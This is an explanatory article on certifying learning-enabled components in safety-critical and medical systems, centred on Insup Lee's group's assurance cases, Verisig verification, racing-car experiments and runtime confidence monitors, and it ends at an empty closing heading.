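# Insup Lee on certifying machine-learning components in safety-critical and medical systems

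## Why does Lee think machine learning is hard to certify?

Insup Lee is a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies software that lives depend on. Much of it runs in cyber-physical systems, where software senses and controls something physical, such as a car or an insulin pump. According to Lee's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), he joined the university in 1983, the year he received his doctorate, and has directed its PRECISE Center, a research group on embedded computing, since 2008. The Association for Computing Machinery made him a fellow for work on real-time scheduling (making sure a computer finishes each task by its deadline) and runtime verification (checking a program against its specification while it runs). He has worked on medical devices since the early 2000s. He lectured on formal methods at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2002, chaired a workshop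 on medical device software in 2005 and later co-supervised a doctoral thesis on infusion pump software.

More recently, Lee has turned to learning-enabled components, the parts of a system that learned their behaviour from data, such as a neural network that detects obstacles. He has written about them mostly with students and colleagues at the PRECISE Center. Those papers contain the technical reasoning, but the positions in them are joint and the wording may not be Lee's own. A 2024 talk abstract gives his view under his name alone, and the titles of his other talks suggest what he emphasises.

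### Certification and the assurance case

Certification is an independent body's decision that a system meets the criteria for use. For a medical device in the United States, the FDA makes that decision through clearance, approval or another form of marketing authorization. *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* (Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020), which Lee co-wrote, describes an exchange in which the manufacturer makes a case that its system meets the criteria and the regulator assesses that case.

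In a conventional insulin pump system with a glucose sensor, the sensor measures the patient's glucose, a controller calculates a dose from a written formula, and the pump delivers it. The patient's glucose then falls, and the sensor reads the new value. Engineers call this a closed loop because the controller's actions change what its sensors measure next. One bad dose alters the readings that follow, so testing the controller on a list of separate readings does not show whether the whole loop is safe.

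To persuade the regulator, the manufacturer can write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the pump, the claim might be that no patient receives more than the prescribed maximum in any hour. The argument might be that the claim holds if the controller never orders more than the maximum and the pump never delivers more than the controller orders. A mathematical proof about a model of the controller could support the first condition, and bench measurements of delivered volume could support the second. As Kaur and colleagues point out, such a proof is only as useful as the model, so the manufacturer also has to argue that the model matches the real device. The same paper also reports that the FDA changed its approval process to allow assurance cases for insulin pumps and that the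 Federal Aviation Administration accepts them for aviation systems.

If a neural network replaces the written formula, the claim and the bench measurements stay the same, but the proof about the controller becomes a problem.

### The diagnosis

Lee states the problem most broadly in the abstract of *Toward High-Assurance Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a half-hour invited talk given on 30 June 2024 at SmartComp, an international conference on smart computing in Osaka. He grants that machine learning may be a revolutionary way to obtain the functions that higher autonomy needs. But he writes that a "current lack of understanding of when and how machine learning works" makes it hard for engineers to guarantee anything about learned components in safety-critical systems. He says impressive experimental results nevertheless led researchers to put learning into loops of perception and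 action, even in driverless cars and aerial vehicles, where safety requirements are very high. He blames this for unreliable behaviour and public failures, including Tesla and drone crashes and an Uber car that ran a red light, and warns that people may lose trust in autonomy.

Lee's abstract only outlines this diagnosis. It does not trace any of the accidents to a particular learned component, so they illustrate his worry more than they support it. The wording is also not only his. *Integrated Static and Dynamic Approaches to High-Assurance for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, a project page of his group at the University of Pennsylvania, has nearly the same sentence about lack of understanding.

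The word "certification" is also missing from the abstract, where Lee writes of guarantees and assurance. Of the selected talks he lists from 2001 to October 2022, many have "assurance" or "assuring" in the title and none has "certification". The PRECISE Center's news page (2025), which runs to May 2025, announces no keynote by him on certification either. Going from "hard to guarantee" to "hard to certify" is therefore partly an inference, but a short one, because a regulator judges a manufacturer's evidence and a guarantee is the strongest kind of evidence a manufacturer can bring. Lee and his co-authors make the connection themselves in the 2020 paper, where they present the assurance case as a way through the approval process.

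In a paper written with Lee, Kaur and colleagues say that the main challenge in building an assurance case for a system with neural networks is that the networks are black boxes. An engineer can read every number in a network and still be unable to tell how it will behave on a slightly disturbed or new input. Assurance cases for conventional systems rely on analysing the system's specification, for example by proof or by working through hazards and how to mitigate them. Kaur and colleagues find these techniques difficult to apply to a network. Large inputs add to the difficulty. One of their examples is a car whose emergency braking depends on a camera image of 1000 by 600 pixels in three colours. Each image contains 1.8 million numbers, so there are too many possible images to check one by one.

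Another obstacle is showing that a learned component's requirements are complete. Earlier researchers had proposed assurance arguments that listed the requirements and argued that the component met them. Kaur and colleagues object that it is hard to come up with a provably exhaustive list. Suppose a pedestrian detector must find adults, children and wheelchair users, by day and by night, and meets every requirement. The argument is still incomplete unless someone can show that the list omits nothing, and it may omit a person carrying a large sheet of plywood. They also object that these arguments give no assurance about the system around the component. They propose stating the safety claim for the whole closed loop instead, for instance that a car never touches the walls of a corridor. That claim is easy to write down even when nobody can fully specify the network that steers the car.

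*Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, a position paper Lee co-wrote with Ruchkin, Cleaveland and others, attributes the difficulty to the models used in verification. Safety guarantees issued before deployment traditionally require a carefully validated model of the system and its environment. According to the paper, models of learned components, and detailed models of the environment, "cannot be fully validated at design time". Its example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the ocean floor. The vehicle's perception network was too complex to include in the model for verification, so the researchers assumed that its readings of distance and heading would stay within a fixed error. They also assumed that the vehicle would respond to commands roughly as the model predicted. Particles in the water can degrade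 the sonar images and break the first assumption, and a strong current can break the second. The vehicle may then hit an obstacle even though the safety proof contains no mistake.

This last difficulty is partly an old one, since a conventional controller can also meet a current that its designers did not foresee. But a learned component's accuracy also depends on how closely the new situation resembles its training data, so an unfamiliar environment undermines the model of the machine as well as the model of the sea. This also makes it the hardest obstacle to overcome. Better tools for analysing networks would help with the black box, and a claim about the whole loop gets around some of the missing requirements, but an engineer with both still wouldn't know before launch how murky the water will be.

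### What established standards demand

Lee and his co-authors start from the network and ask what they can prove about it, while Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, starts from the rules in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. He uses civil aviation as his model because of its safety record. Aviation engineers begin with requirements and safety analyses and refine them step by step into a specification, a design and code. At every step they must demonstrate traceability, meaning they can follow each element back to the requirements and safety analyses that called for it.

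The best case is a requirement precise enough to check, which Goodloe calls an "actionable specification". He defines a system S as correct if, whenever it starts with condition ψ true, it finishes with condition φ true. For the insulin controller, ψ might be that the glucose reading is within the sensor's working range, and φ that the ordered dose is no larger than the maximum. Any behaviour that violates φ is unwanted by definition, so a tester knows what to look for.

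Testers must then show that they have exercised the code thoroughly. For the most critical aviation software, the DO-178C guideline requires, among other things, that tests produce every possible outcome of each decision in the code and of each condition within a decision. If a line of the pump's code reads "stop the insulin if glucose is below 70 or the sensor has failed", the tests have to include low and normal glucose, a working and a failed sensor, and cases where the insulin stops and where it continues. Measuring coverage also reveals code that the tests never reach, which may do something nobody asked for.

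These methods are hard to apply to neural networks, which contain few branches of this kind. Testers often check instead whether each artificial neuron became active at least once, which Goodloe considers easy to achieve and not very meaningful. Traceability is also hard to establish when, as he puts it, "the data is the algorithm". He sees the lack of a specification as the deepest problem, observing that a developer may have many gigabytes of bird photographs and still have no specification of a hummingbird.

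He does allow exceptions, and one of the few is local robustness. A classifier N is robust at an input x₀, within a distance δ, if

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ δ implies N(x) = N(x₀) for every x.

The formula means that small changes to the input do not change the network's answer. Software can check this, which helps explain why so many researchers study it. But the formula only compares the network's answers with each other, so a robust network that mistakes x₀ for something else will make the same mistake for every nearby input.

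*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, the US advisory body on science and engineering, reaches much the same view from a wider range of industries. Its background includes IEC 61508, a basic international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, and the V-model, a sequence that runs down from requirements through design to implementation and back up through verification and validation. In traditional design, each component has a written functional specification, whereas a learned component has a set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the hope that the component behaves sensibly on inputs that fall between its training examples.

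The National Academies report describes machine-learning systems that did not work reliably outside their training conditions. One system that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. Medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital often perform poorly at hospitals with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. Learning methods tend to reduce average error in ways that worsen performance on rare cases, which are the cases that matter in safety engineering, so errors rise when those cases become common. The report finds that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards and that developers must redesign them to maintain verified levels of accuracy across all intended operating conditions. It also supports Ruchkin and colleagues on the limits of early validation. Detectors for novel inputs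 depend on the training data having varied in every way that will matter later, which engineers cannot check before deployment.

Lee does not make this comparison with the standards himself. He names no standard in the 2024 abstract, and Kaur and colleagues mention the two regulators but no software safety standard. Goodloe argues that learned components fail the tests of DO-178C, and the finding about safety-critical standards comes from the National Academies report. Both fit what Lee's group has written, but neither is evidence of his opinion of any particular standard. Existing standards also differ in kind. UL 4600, which covers autonomous products, is built around a safety case in which evidence and reasoning must support every claim, which is close to the form of argument Lee's group favours.

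Goodloe and Lee's group also differ in emphasis, which affects what one would work on next. If opacity is the main problem, tools that analyse networks should bring certification closer. Goodloe doubts that insight alone would be enough. He writes that explanations of a network's inner workings help developers to debug, but that their effect on assurance is unclear. On his account, someone could understand a bird classifier completely and still have nothing to check it against. The 2020 paper partly concedes this, since it lists the formalization of requirements for perception networks among the work still to do. Goodloe's position seems stronger for perception. Opacity matters more for control, where engineers can often say what the system must never do.

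### Present methods, or any method?

Lee's texts support only a cautious form of the claim that present methods cannot certify machine-learning components, not the stronger claim that no method ever could. The abstract describes the lack of understanding as "current" and guarantees as "challenging". Kaur and colleagues write that black boxes make the usual analysis difficult, but they argue that assurance cases can still be used for systems with neural networks. They call their two worked examples "no more than illustrations" and do not try to convince anyone that the systems in them are safe. The paper offers a way to structure the argument but does not show that a regulator would accept a finished one.

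Goodloe thinks the prospects for certification depend on the task. He considers aircraft collision avoidance within reach because engineers know how to build such systems by conventional means and can therefore write specifications for checking a learned version. They have no such conventional methods for perception, which he expects to remain a matter of basic research for some time. He does not rule out certification there, however. He points to mathematical work on extracting checkable properties from large data sets, and notes that engineers can sometimes use other components to keep a system safe when the learned one has no specification.

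Lee's joint work comes closest to an impossibility claim when Ruchkin and colleagues state that certain models cannot be fully validated at design time. They don't describe this limit as temporary. But it applies only to what can be established before deployment, and they immediately add that "we certainly cannot abandon design-time assurance". They want to keep the proofs and tests and complement them with monitoring while the system runs.

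## What can be shown before a system is deployed?

Most of the evidence a manufacturer can gather before deployment concerns a model of the system, such as a set of equations for how a car moves and what its sensors measure. In their paper on assurance cases, Kaur and colleagues therefore split the safety claim in two. The manufacturer has to show that the model is safe with the actual neural network connected to it, and that the model matches the real machine. The paper offers two reusable outlines, called patterns, for arguing that the model is safe.

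In the modular pattern, engineers pick a property of the network, show that the rest of the system is safe with any network that has this property, and then show separately that their own network has it. For an insulin pump, the property might be that the network never orders more than a set dose, whatever the glucose readings. This keeps the network out of the analysis of the whole loop, so engineers can use existing tools for conventional systems. But they have to find a property that the network has and that is strong enough to keep the system safe.

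In the holistic pattern, engineers analyse the network and the rest of the system together to check whether the whole loop can reach an unsafe state. They don't have to find a separate specification for the network, but the analysis takes much more computation. In 2020, Kaur and colleagues knew of tools that could verify a loop when the network was a controller, but none that could when the network processed camera images, because the inputs were too large.

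### Two driving examples

The paper illustrates the holistic pattern with a one-tenth-scale racing car that drives through an empty hallway at constant throttle. A small neural network steers the car using readings from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The safety claim is that the car's distance from the walls stays above zero at every time step, from every starting position in a given set. A verification tool called Verisig provides evidence that the claim holds for the model. To justify using the model to represent the real car, Kaur and colleagues argue that its equations of motion work well for front-steered cars at low speed, and that its LiDAR equations follow from the known shape of the hallway. However, the LiDAR equations assume an ideal, noise-free sensor, and the researchers acknowledge that such sensor models are hard to validate.

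The modular example is a car on a desert highway with a stationary car ahead. Its automatic emergency braking system can use radar to find obstacles within 30 metres, but beyond that it relies entirely on a neural network that processes camera images. When the system detects an obstacle, it brakes fully. The claim is that the car never hits the stationary one if it starts further away than its braking distance. At highway speed, this depends on the network, because a car that travels at 30 metres per second and slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 56 metres to stop, which is beyond the radar's range.

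Kaur and colleagues assume that the network never misclassifies the stationary car, then use Breach, a falsification tool, to search the simplified loop for a collision. They still have to justify the assumption, but the space of possible images is too large to search directly, so they borrow a method that replaces the network with a simpler function whose only input is the stationary car's two-dimensional position. Engineers sample positions, collect those that the simpler function misclassifies, turn them back into images and check whether the real network misclassifies them too.

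The authors state two claims in this argument without support. One is that the model of everything except the network is accurate. The other is that the simpler function is a safe substitute, so that it misclassifies every position that the network misclassifies. If the network misses a car 45 metres ahead and slightly to the left, but the simpler function classifies that position correctly, engineers following this method would never test the image showing that car. Even with support for both claims, the evidence would be weaker than a proof, because a search that finds no collision may have overlooked one. The authors offered both examples only as illustrations.

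### How Verisig verifies a closed loop

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018), another paper that Lee co-wrote, describes how the tool of the same name analyses a network and a vehicle together. This is difficult because differential equations describe how a vehicle moves, whereas a network computes its output in a single pass through layers of artificial neurons. The tool therefore turns the network into differential equations as well.

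Each neuron combines its inputs into one number x and outputs σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and its derivative has a simple form:

dσ/dx = σ(x)(1 − σ(x))

Ivanov and colleagues introduce an artificial time t and define g(t) = σ(tx). At t = 0, g is 0.5 whatever x is. At t = 1, g equals σ(x), which is the neuron's output. By the chain rule,

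dg/dt = x · g(1 − g)

Starting at 0.5 and following this equation for one unit of artificial time therefore gives the neuron's output. If x is 2, g rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, which is σ(2).

All the neurons in a layer follow their equations at the same time. At t = 1, their outputs determine the values of x for the next layer, every g returns to 0.5 and the clock restarts. This turns the network into a hybrid system, which changes continuously within a mode and jumps from one mode to the next. Each layer has its own mode. Engineers already model vehicles as hybrid systems, so they can combine the network's model with the vehicle's. The method also works for the hyperbolic tangent, a similar curve, but not for the functions made of straight-line pieces that many networks use.

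Another tool, Flow*, then computes a set that contains every state the joined system can reach from a range of starting points. If the set contains no unsafe state, the model is safe from all of those starting points. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because Flow* overestimates the set and the system may never enter that state.

In one of the paper's tests, a network had to drive an underpowered car up a hill by first climbing the opposite slope to gain momentum. Researchers normally call this task solved when the average score over 100 trials is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues proved that the network would score at least 90 from every starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. They could not prove this for positions between −0.60 and −0.59, where they found a start that scored only 88. Ordinary testing, which averages the scores, could easily have missed that failure.

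### From the model to the real car

The hallway car was a harder test. In *Case Study* (2019), Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, again including Lee, used it to find the limits of verification. They trained networks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, then tried to prove that the car would never come within 0.3 metres of a wall during seven seconds of driving, long enough to take one turn. The full LiDAR scan has 1,081 rays, but Verisig could handle only about 40. The researchers divided the problem into 100 pieces, and with 41 rays, 2 of them were still unfinished after 24 hours. With 61 rays, they got no result.

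The network accounted for only about a tenth of the verification time. Most of the rest went on the model of the car and its surroundings, especially the LiDAR. Near a corner, if the car's position is even slightly uncertain, a ray could hit either of two walls, and the analysis has to follow each possibility separately. The work grows exponentially with the number of rays. In this study, describing what the sensor would measure was harder than analysing the network, although Lee generally stresses how little anyone understands about learned components.

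The researchers, who had used two learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3, then ran twelve of the controllers on the real car with 21 rays. Each controller ran ten times with most of the hallway's reflective surfaces covered and ten times with the hallway as it was. A reflected ray makes it appear that there is no wall in that direction.

| Controllers | Verified | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, hallway unmodified |
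|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 1 | yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 2 | yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| DDPG, 64 neurons per layer, no. 3 | no | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| DDPG, 128 neurons per layer (three) | none | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, both sizes (six) | five | 55 of 60 | 54 of 60 |

With the surfaces covered, about 90% of the runs were safe. The rate was practically the same for the seven verified controllers (64 of 70 runs) and the five unverified ones (45 of 50). Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the real environment resembles the model. Their figures support the narrower claim that the model described the covered hallway well, but they don't show that verified controllers were safer there.

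In the unmodified hallway, two verified controllers completed 0 and 2 safe runs out of ten, while a third of the same design, which Verisig had failed to verify within the time limit, completed 8. The proofs assumed a LiDAR that never loses a ray, but the one in the experiments lost several at once. The 2020 assurance case therefore relies on a noiseless-sensor model that the experiments had already undermined for an ordinary hallway.

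The two verified controllers that did badly in the unmodified hallway had also been harder to verify. The researchers had to cut the range of starting positions for these two into pieces 0.2 centimetres wide before the proof succeeded, compared with 0.5 centimetres for the five verified TD3 controllers. They take the need for smaller pieces as a sign that a network may be more sensitive to disturbed inputs. They also reproduced the crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn, but could not train a controller that withstood such faults.

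### How far verification has come by 2026

Tools for checking a network on its own now attempt far larger problems than the controllers Verisig could handle in the racing-car study, which had about 250 neurons. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe test problems that include an image classifier with 138 million parameters. For vision transformers, a more complicated kind of image network, the problem-setters used versions cut down to two or three layers because the full designs are so hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. Progress in these tools mainly helps the modular pattern, where engineers need a separate proof about the network.

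Verification has also progressed for closed loops with cameras, which Kaur and colleagues considered out of reach in 2020. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) analysed a car with camera-based emergency braking. They replaced the camera with a generative model, a network that produces the image a camera would record in a given state. They then divided the possible starting states into cells and tried to prove each cell safe or find a failure in it. On the greyscale version of this benchmark, the best earlier verifier had left 38% of the states unresolved, and the new procedure resolved all of them. On the colour version, which had no previously reported results, it resolved over 80%.

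"Resolved" cells include those where the researchers found a failure, so these percentages measure how often the method gives an answer, not how safe the car is. The guarantee applies to a real car only as far as the generated images match what its camera records. Akinwande and colleagues trained the colour version's image model on simulated pictures, so a manufacturer would still have to compare its output with images from a real camera.

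In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) measure how wrong the network's estimates are instead of modelling the sensor in detail. The team includes Ivanov and Ruchkin, both earlier co-authors of Lee's. One of their examples is again a one-tenth-scale racing car with LiDAR. Suppose engineers record the largest error in each of 99 runs. The largest error in a new run will then not exceed the 95th smallest of those values with a probability of at least 95%, provided the new run comes from the same conditions. The researchers use such bounds to analyse all the states the system can reach, with separate bounds for different regions because errors depend on the car's speed and orientation.

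This approach is close to the modular pattern, but it uses a measured probability instead of an assumption about the network that is treated as certain. It suits the hallway better than the 2019 model did, because the recorded errors would include those caused by lost rays. But the guarantee is no longer absolute, and it stops applying if the car moves to a hallway with different reflections.

Proofs can also cover longer periods. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a model of a highway car with a neural controller avoids collisions on a trip of any length, though only in a single lane. In the process they found inconsistencies between the written specification for the task and the simulator that came with it, before anyone had compared either with a real car. They also found numerous counterexamples in the simulator.

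### Edward A. Lee's objection

Edward A. Lee (not Insup Lee), a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that engineers can have both proof and machine intelligence. In the abstract of his keynote *Certainty or Intelligence* (2024), he suggests that the two "may be fundamentally incompatible", and in the slides for an April 2024 talk of the same title, he calls them contradictory.

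His main argument uses Bayes' law, the rule for updating a probability after an observation. Let S be a statement such as "the car will stay in the lane" and O an observation of how the car behaved:

p(S | O) = p(O | S) p(S) / p(O)

Someone who is certain of S sets p(S) = 1. Then p(O | S) equals p(O), so p(S | O) is also 1, whatever the observation O is. That person therefore cannot learn from observation, and Edward Lee holds that intelligence requires adapting to circumstances not seen before.

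The algebra is correct, but it applies to one statement at a time. Engineers can be certain that a limiter keeps a car below a given speed and still let the car learn everything else about driving. Edward Lee himself proposes a similar limit on the actions an AI can take, modeled on the flight-envelope protection that limits what a pilot can do. The networks in the Verisig studies had also finished learning before anyone verified them. The argument is stronger against certainty about a model. An engineer who gave probability 1 to the statement that the LiDAR always detects the wall would still be certain of it after ten crashes in a row.

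*A Conjecture on a Fundamental Trade-Off between Certainty and Scope* (2025) contains a milder version of this objection. It conjectures that the closer a system's worst-case probability of error gets to zero, the narrower its range of inputs and tasks has to be. If true, this would make it harder to certify a car for every road than for one hallway, but it would not rule out certification, because an assurance case already concerns a stated use in a stated environment.

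Edward Lee argues on practical grounds that formal methods give confidence only in a model, never in a system, and show no promise of scaling to deep networks and reinforcement learning. In 2019, with 40 rays out of 1,081, he seemed right about scaling. The 2026 braking results suggest he was too pessimistic about systems of modest size, but the cut-down transformers in the competition suggest that formal methods are still far from handling large networks.

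His point about models has held up much better, and nothing in the later work refutes it. Insup Lee's co-authored papers of 2018 to 2020 came before the talk, so they are not responses to it, but Kaur and colleagues had already accepted the point by requiring a separate claim that the model matches reality. The project page of Lee's group at the University of Pennsylvania likewise describes design-time guarantees as holding under certain assumptions about the environment, which monitoring must check while the vehicle operates.

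## How would evidence from operation complete the case?

In a position paper, Ruchkin, Lee and colleagues outline how a vehicle could check the assumptions behind its safety proof while it travels. Engineers list the assumptions and build a monitor for each. Each monitor outputs a confidence, an estimate of the probability that its assumption holds, and another program combines these into one figure for the whole system.

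Engineers already use other kinds of monitor. A typical collision monitor uses a fixed margin to warn when a vehicle is too close to an obstacle for its speed. More advanced monitors predict where the vehicle is heading, but they need the same models of motion and perception that are in doubt. Ruchkin and colleagues complain that such monitors make no use of the work that went into the proof. They want to know how likely the proof is to still apply, given what the vehicle has observed so far.

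### Why the figure is a lower bound

Let A mean that every assumption the proof needs is true, and S that the system stays safe. The proof shows that S follows from A, so

P(S) = P(A) + P(S | not A) · P(not A)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(S) is at least P(A). That term covers cases where an assumption fails but the system stays safe. For example, the vehicle may misjudge its distance from the pipeline by more than the proof allows, but in a harmless direction. A combined confidence of 0.8 therefore means at least an 80% chance of safety, and it may be much higher.

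This reasoning needs a sound proof, because a bug in the verification tool could let the system fail even when every assumption holds. It also needs a complete list of assumptions, since the monitors check only the listed ones. Finally, the monitors' confidence must be calibrated, so that when a monitor outputs 0.95, its assumption holds in about 95% of such cases. Strictly, the bound requires only that confidence is never too high, but confidence that is too low causes false alarms.

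Completeness looks like the hardest of these conditions to meet, because proving that a list of assumptions is exhaustive is as hard as proving it for the lists of requirements that Lee and his co-authors criticised in 2020.

### The underwater vehicle

The pipeline vehicle has a forward sonar for obstacles and a side sonar for the pipeline. One neural network detects obstacles, another estimates where the pipeline is, and a third steers. Ruchkin and colleagues discuss six of the assumptions behind its safety proof:

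- A1: the vehicle is in a state from which the proof succeeded.
- A2: the vehicle moves as the model predicts, within an error bound.
- A3: the error in the measured distance to an obstacle stays within a bound.
- A4: the errors in distance and heading relative to the pipeline stay within bounds.
- A5: the detector misses no obstacle.
- A6: the detector reports no obstacle that isn't there.

Requiring all six at every moment would make the figure needlessly low. A1, A2 and A4 always matter. If the detector reports an obstacle, it has not missed it, so A5 is irrelevant. If it reports nothing, there is no false detection and no measured distance, so A6 and A3 are irrelevant. The proof therefore needs:

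- with an obstacle reported: A1, A2, A3, A4 and A6
- with no obstacle reported: A1, A2, A4 and A5

The formula printed in the position paper swaps A5 and A6, which contradicts the explanation just above it. This is probably a slip, but it would matter in a working monitor. When no obstacle is reported, a monitor using the printed formula would check for false detections, which are impossible in that case, and would not check for a missed rock.

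Even the corrected version depends on an unlisted assumption that the vehicle never meets two obstacles at once. A detector that reports one rock can still miss another. This shows how easily even specialists can overlook an assumption in a short example.

The monitors also have to work without access to the true values. If D_T is the true distance to an obstacle and D_O the measured one, A3 is the assumption that |D_T − D_O| ≤ ε for some fixed ε. The vehicle only has D_O, so its monitor has to estimate from indirect signs how likely A3 is to hold. A blurry sonar image can cause missed obstacles, false detections and meaningless distances, so Ruchkin and colleagues want one probabilistic model for all the assumptions about the same component.

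### Combining the confidences

In an example with invented numbers, suppose the detector reports no obstacle and each of the four relevant assumptions has a confidence of 0.95. If the assumptions are independent, the probability that all four hold is 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. If nobody knows how they depend on each other, the probability is at least 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.80, the value when no two of them ever fail together.

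Dependence between the assumptions makes little difference to the bound here, but the number of assumptions matters a great deal. With twenty assumptions, each held with confidence 0.95, the combined confidence is 0.36 if they are independent, but the guaranteed minimum without assuming independence is zero. To guarantee 0.999 from four assumptions, a certifier would need a confidence of 0.99975 in each.

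The position paper only sketched how to combine confidences. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), again with Lee as a co-author, worked out and tested how to do it in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*. Their simplest rule multiplies the confidences, as in the 0.81 above. They remark that treating assumptions as independent is conservative unless the assumptions share a cause of failure, which seems backwards for assumptions that must all hold. If murky water breaks several at once, the chance that all of them hold is higher than the product. The remark fits backup sensors, where one working sensor is enough. If two sensors each have a 0.95 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 0.9975 if they fail independently, but only 0.95 if they always fail together.

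The researchers also proved limits on how far the product can overstate the probability that the assumptions hold, but only for two monitors and under further conditions on how the monitors relate to each other. These limits are loose. If each monitor is accurate to within 0.05, the limit on the overstatement is 0.30, so a combined confidence of 0.55 guarantees a probability of only 0.25. The actual error may be far smaller, but a certifier who wanted a proof could not count on that.

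### Tests on a car and an underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in simulation on two systems. The first was the underpowered car from the Verisig study, which now had to reach the hilltop within 110 steps. The researchers added sensor noise and sometimes made the hill steeper than the proof assumed. The second was the underwater vehicle, which had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from the pipeline for the next 30 seconds. It had a 33% chance of a fin sticking and limiting how sharply it could turn. They collected 2,002 runs of the car and 194 of the underwater vehicle.

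Each system had two monitors. A state monitor estimated whether the system had started in, or was currently in, conditions the proof covered. A motion monitor tested whether recent movements fitted the model. The researchers calibrated the monitors on half of the data, tested them on the other half and repeated this with 20 random splits.

The table shows how well the confidences predicted actual safety. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen safe moment received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. To find the largest overstatement, the researchers sorted the confidences into ten bands and took the band where average confidence most exceeded the actual rate of safety.

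| Method | Car: ranking score | Car: largest overstatement | Vehicle: ranking score | Vehicle: largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Motion monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.76 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Bayesian estimate from both | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.22 |

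The product predicted safety better than either monitor alone. Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate sometimes did better still, but they need data on how the two monitors behave together, whereas the product can combine monitors that engineers develop separately. The stuck-fin case also partly answers the worry about completeness. Nobody had to list fin faults as a hazard, because a stuck fin makes the vehicle move differently from the model and so violates the assumption about motion.

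However, the product was not a lower bound in these tests. In its worst band, it overstated the chance of safety by 0.18 on both systems. Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overstatement but nearly tripled the average calibration error, from 0.11 to 0.31. For the car, it barely helped, because the motion monitor's highest confidences became even less reliable. They suggest using confidence as "an early warning rather than a final arbiter of safety", which is a sensible reading of their results and gives confidence a more modest role than it has in the position paper.

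### Unfamiliar inputs

Many researchers monitor a learned component by looking for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025), Lin, Dutta, Lee and colleagues argue that such inputs are often the wrong thing to monitor. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Many of these changes produced movements unlike any in training, but the pole stayed up, so an alarm for every unfamiliar input would have been false in those cases.

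They monitor safety itself instead. At each step, a learned predictor uses the system's last five states to forecast the next five. The monitor uses this forecast to compute a safety margin ρ̂, such as the car's smallest predicted distance to a wall minus the required 0.3 metres. It then subtracts an allowance C for prediction error and raises an alarm if the result is negative.

The size of C depends on how wrong recent forecasts have been. The monitor sets C so that a share δₜ of the recorded errors exceed it, and adjusts that share after every step:

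δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target failure rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues used δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each failure lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which tends to widen the allowance, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes offset one failure, so in the long run the allowance is large enough about 90% of the time, no matter how unfamiliar the conditions are.

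The monitor also saves the cases it predicted badly, and engineers use them to train additional predictors. The system then picks the predictor that best fits the current situation. Lin and colleagues tested this on a simulated version of the hallway car with five of its 21 LiDAR rays missing, and on a racing car that had been trained with one other vehicle on the track and was tested with up to five.

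| Monitor | Hallway: violations predicted | Hallway: alarms correct | Track: violations predicted | Track: alarms correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone | 48% | 100% | 82% | 71% |
| With error allowance | 56% | 92% | 97% | 54% |
| With allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 98% | 59% |

The full method also gave more warning in the hallway, averaging 4.75 steps out of a possible five, compared with 2.9 for the forecast alone. But the 94% applies after retraining on runs with the same fault, so the 56% in the middle row is probably a better guide to the first time a car loses five rays.

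The theorem guarantees only an average over time, which is less than PRECISE (2025) suggested when it said the framework provides "formal safety guarantees". With the researchers' settings, their formula gives an average of at least 79.5% over 200 steps, rising towards 90% in longer runs. The failures could still all come at the moments that matter most, and Lin and colleagues report sudden drops in difficult places such as sharp corners.

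This method also differs from the position paper's in not using a proof. It can therefore monitor a system that nobody has managed to verify, but it cannot show whether an existing proof still applies.

### Can anyone trust the monitors?

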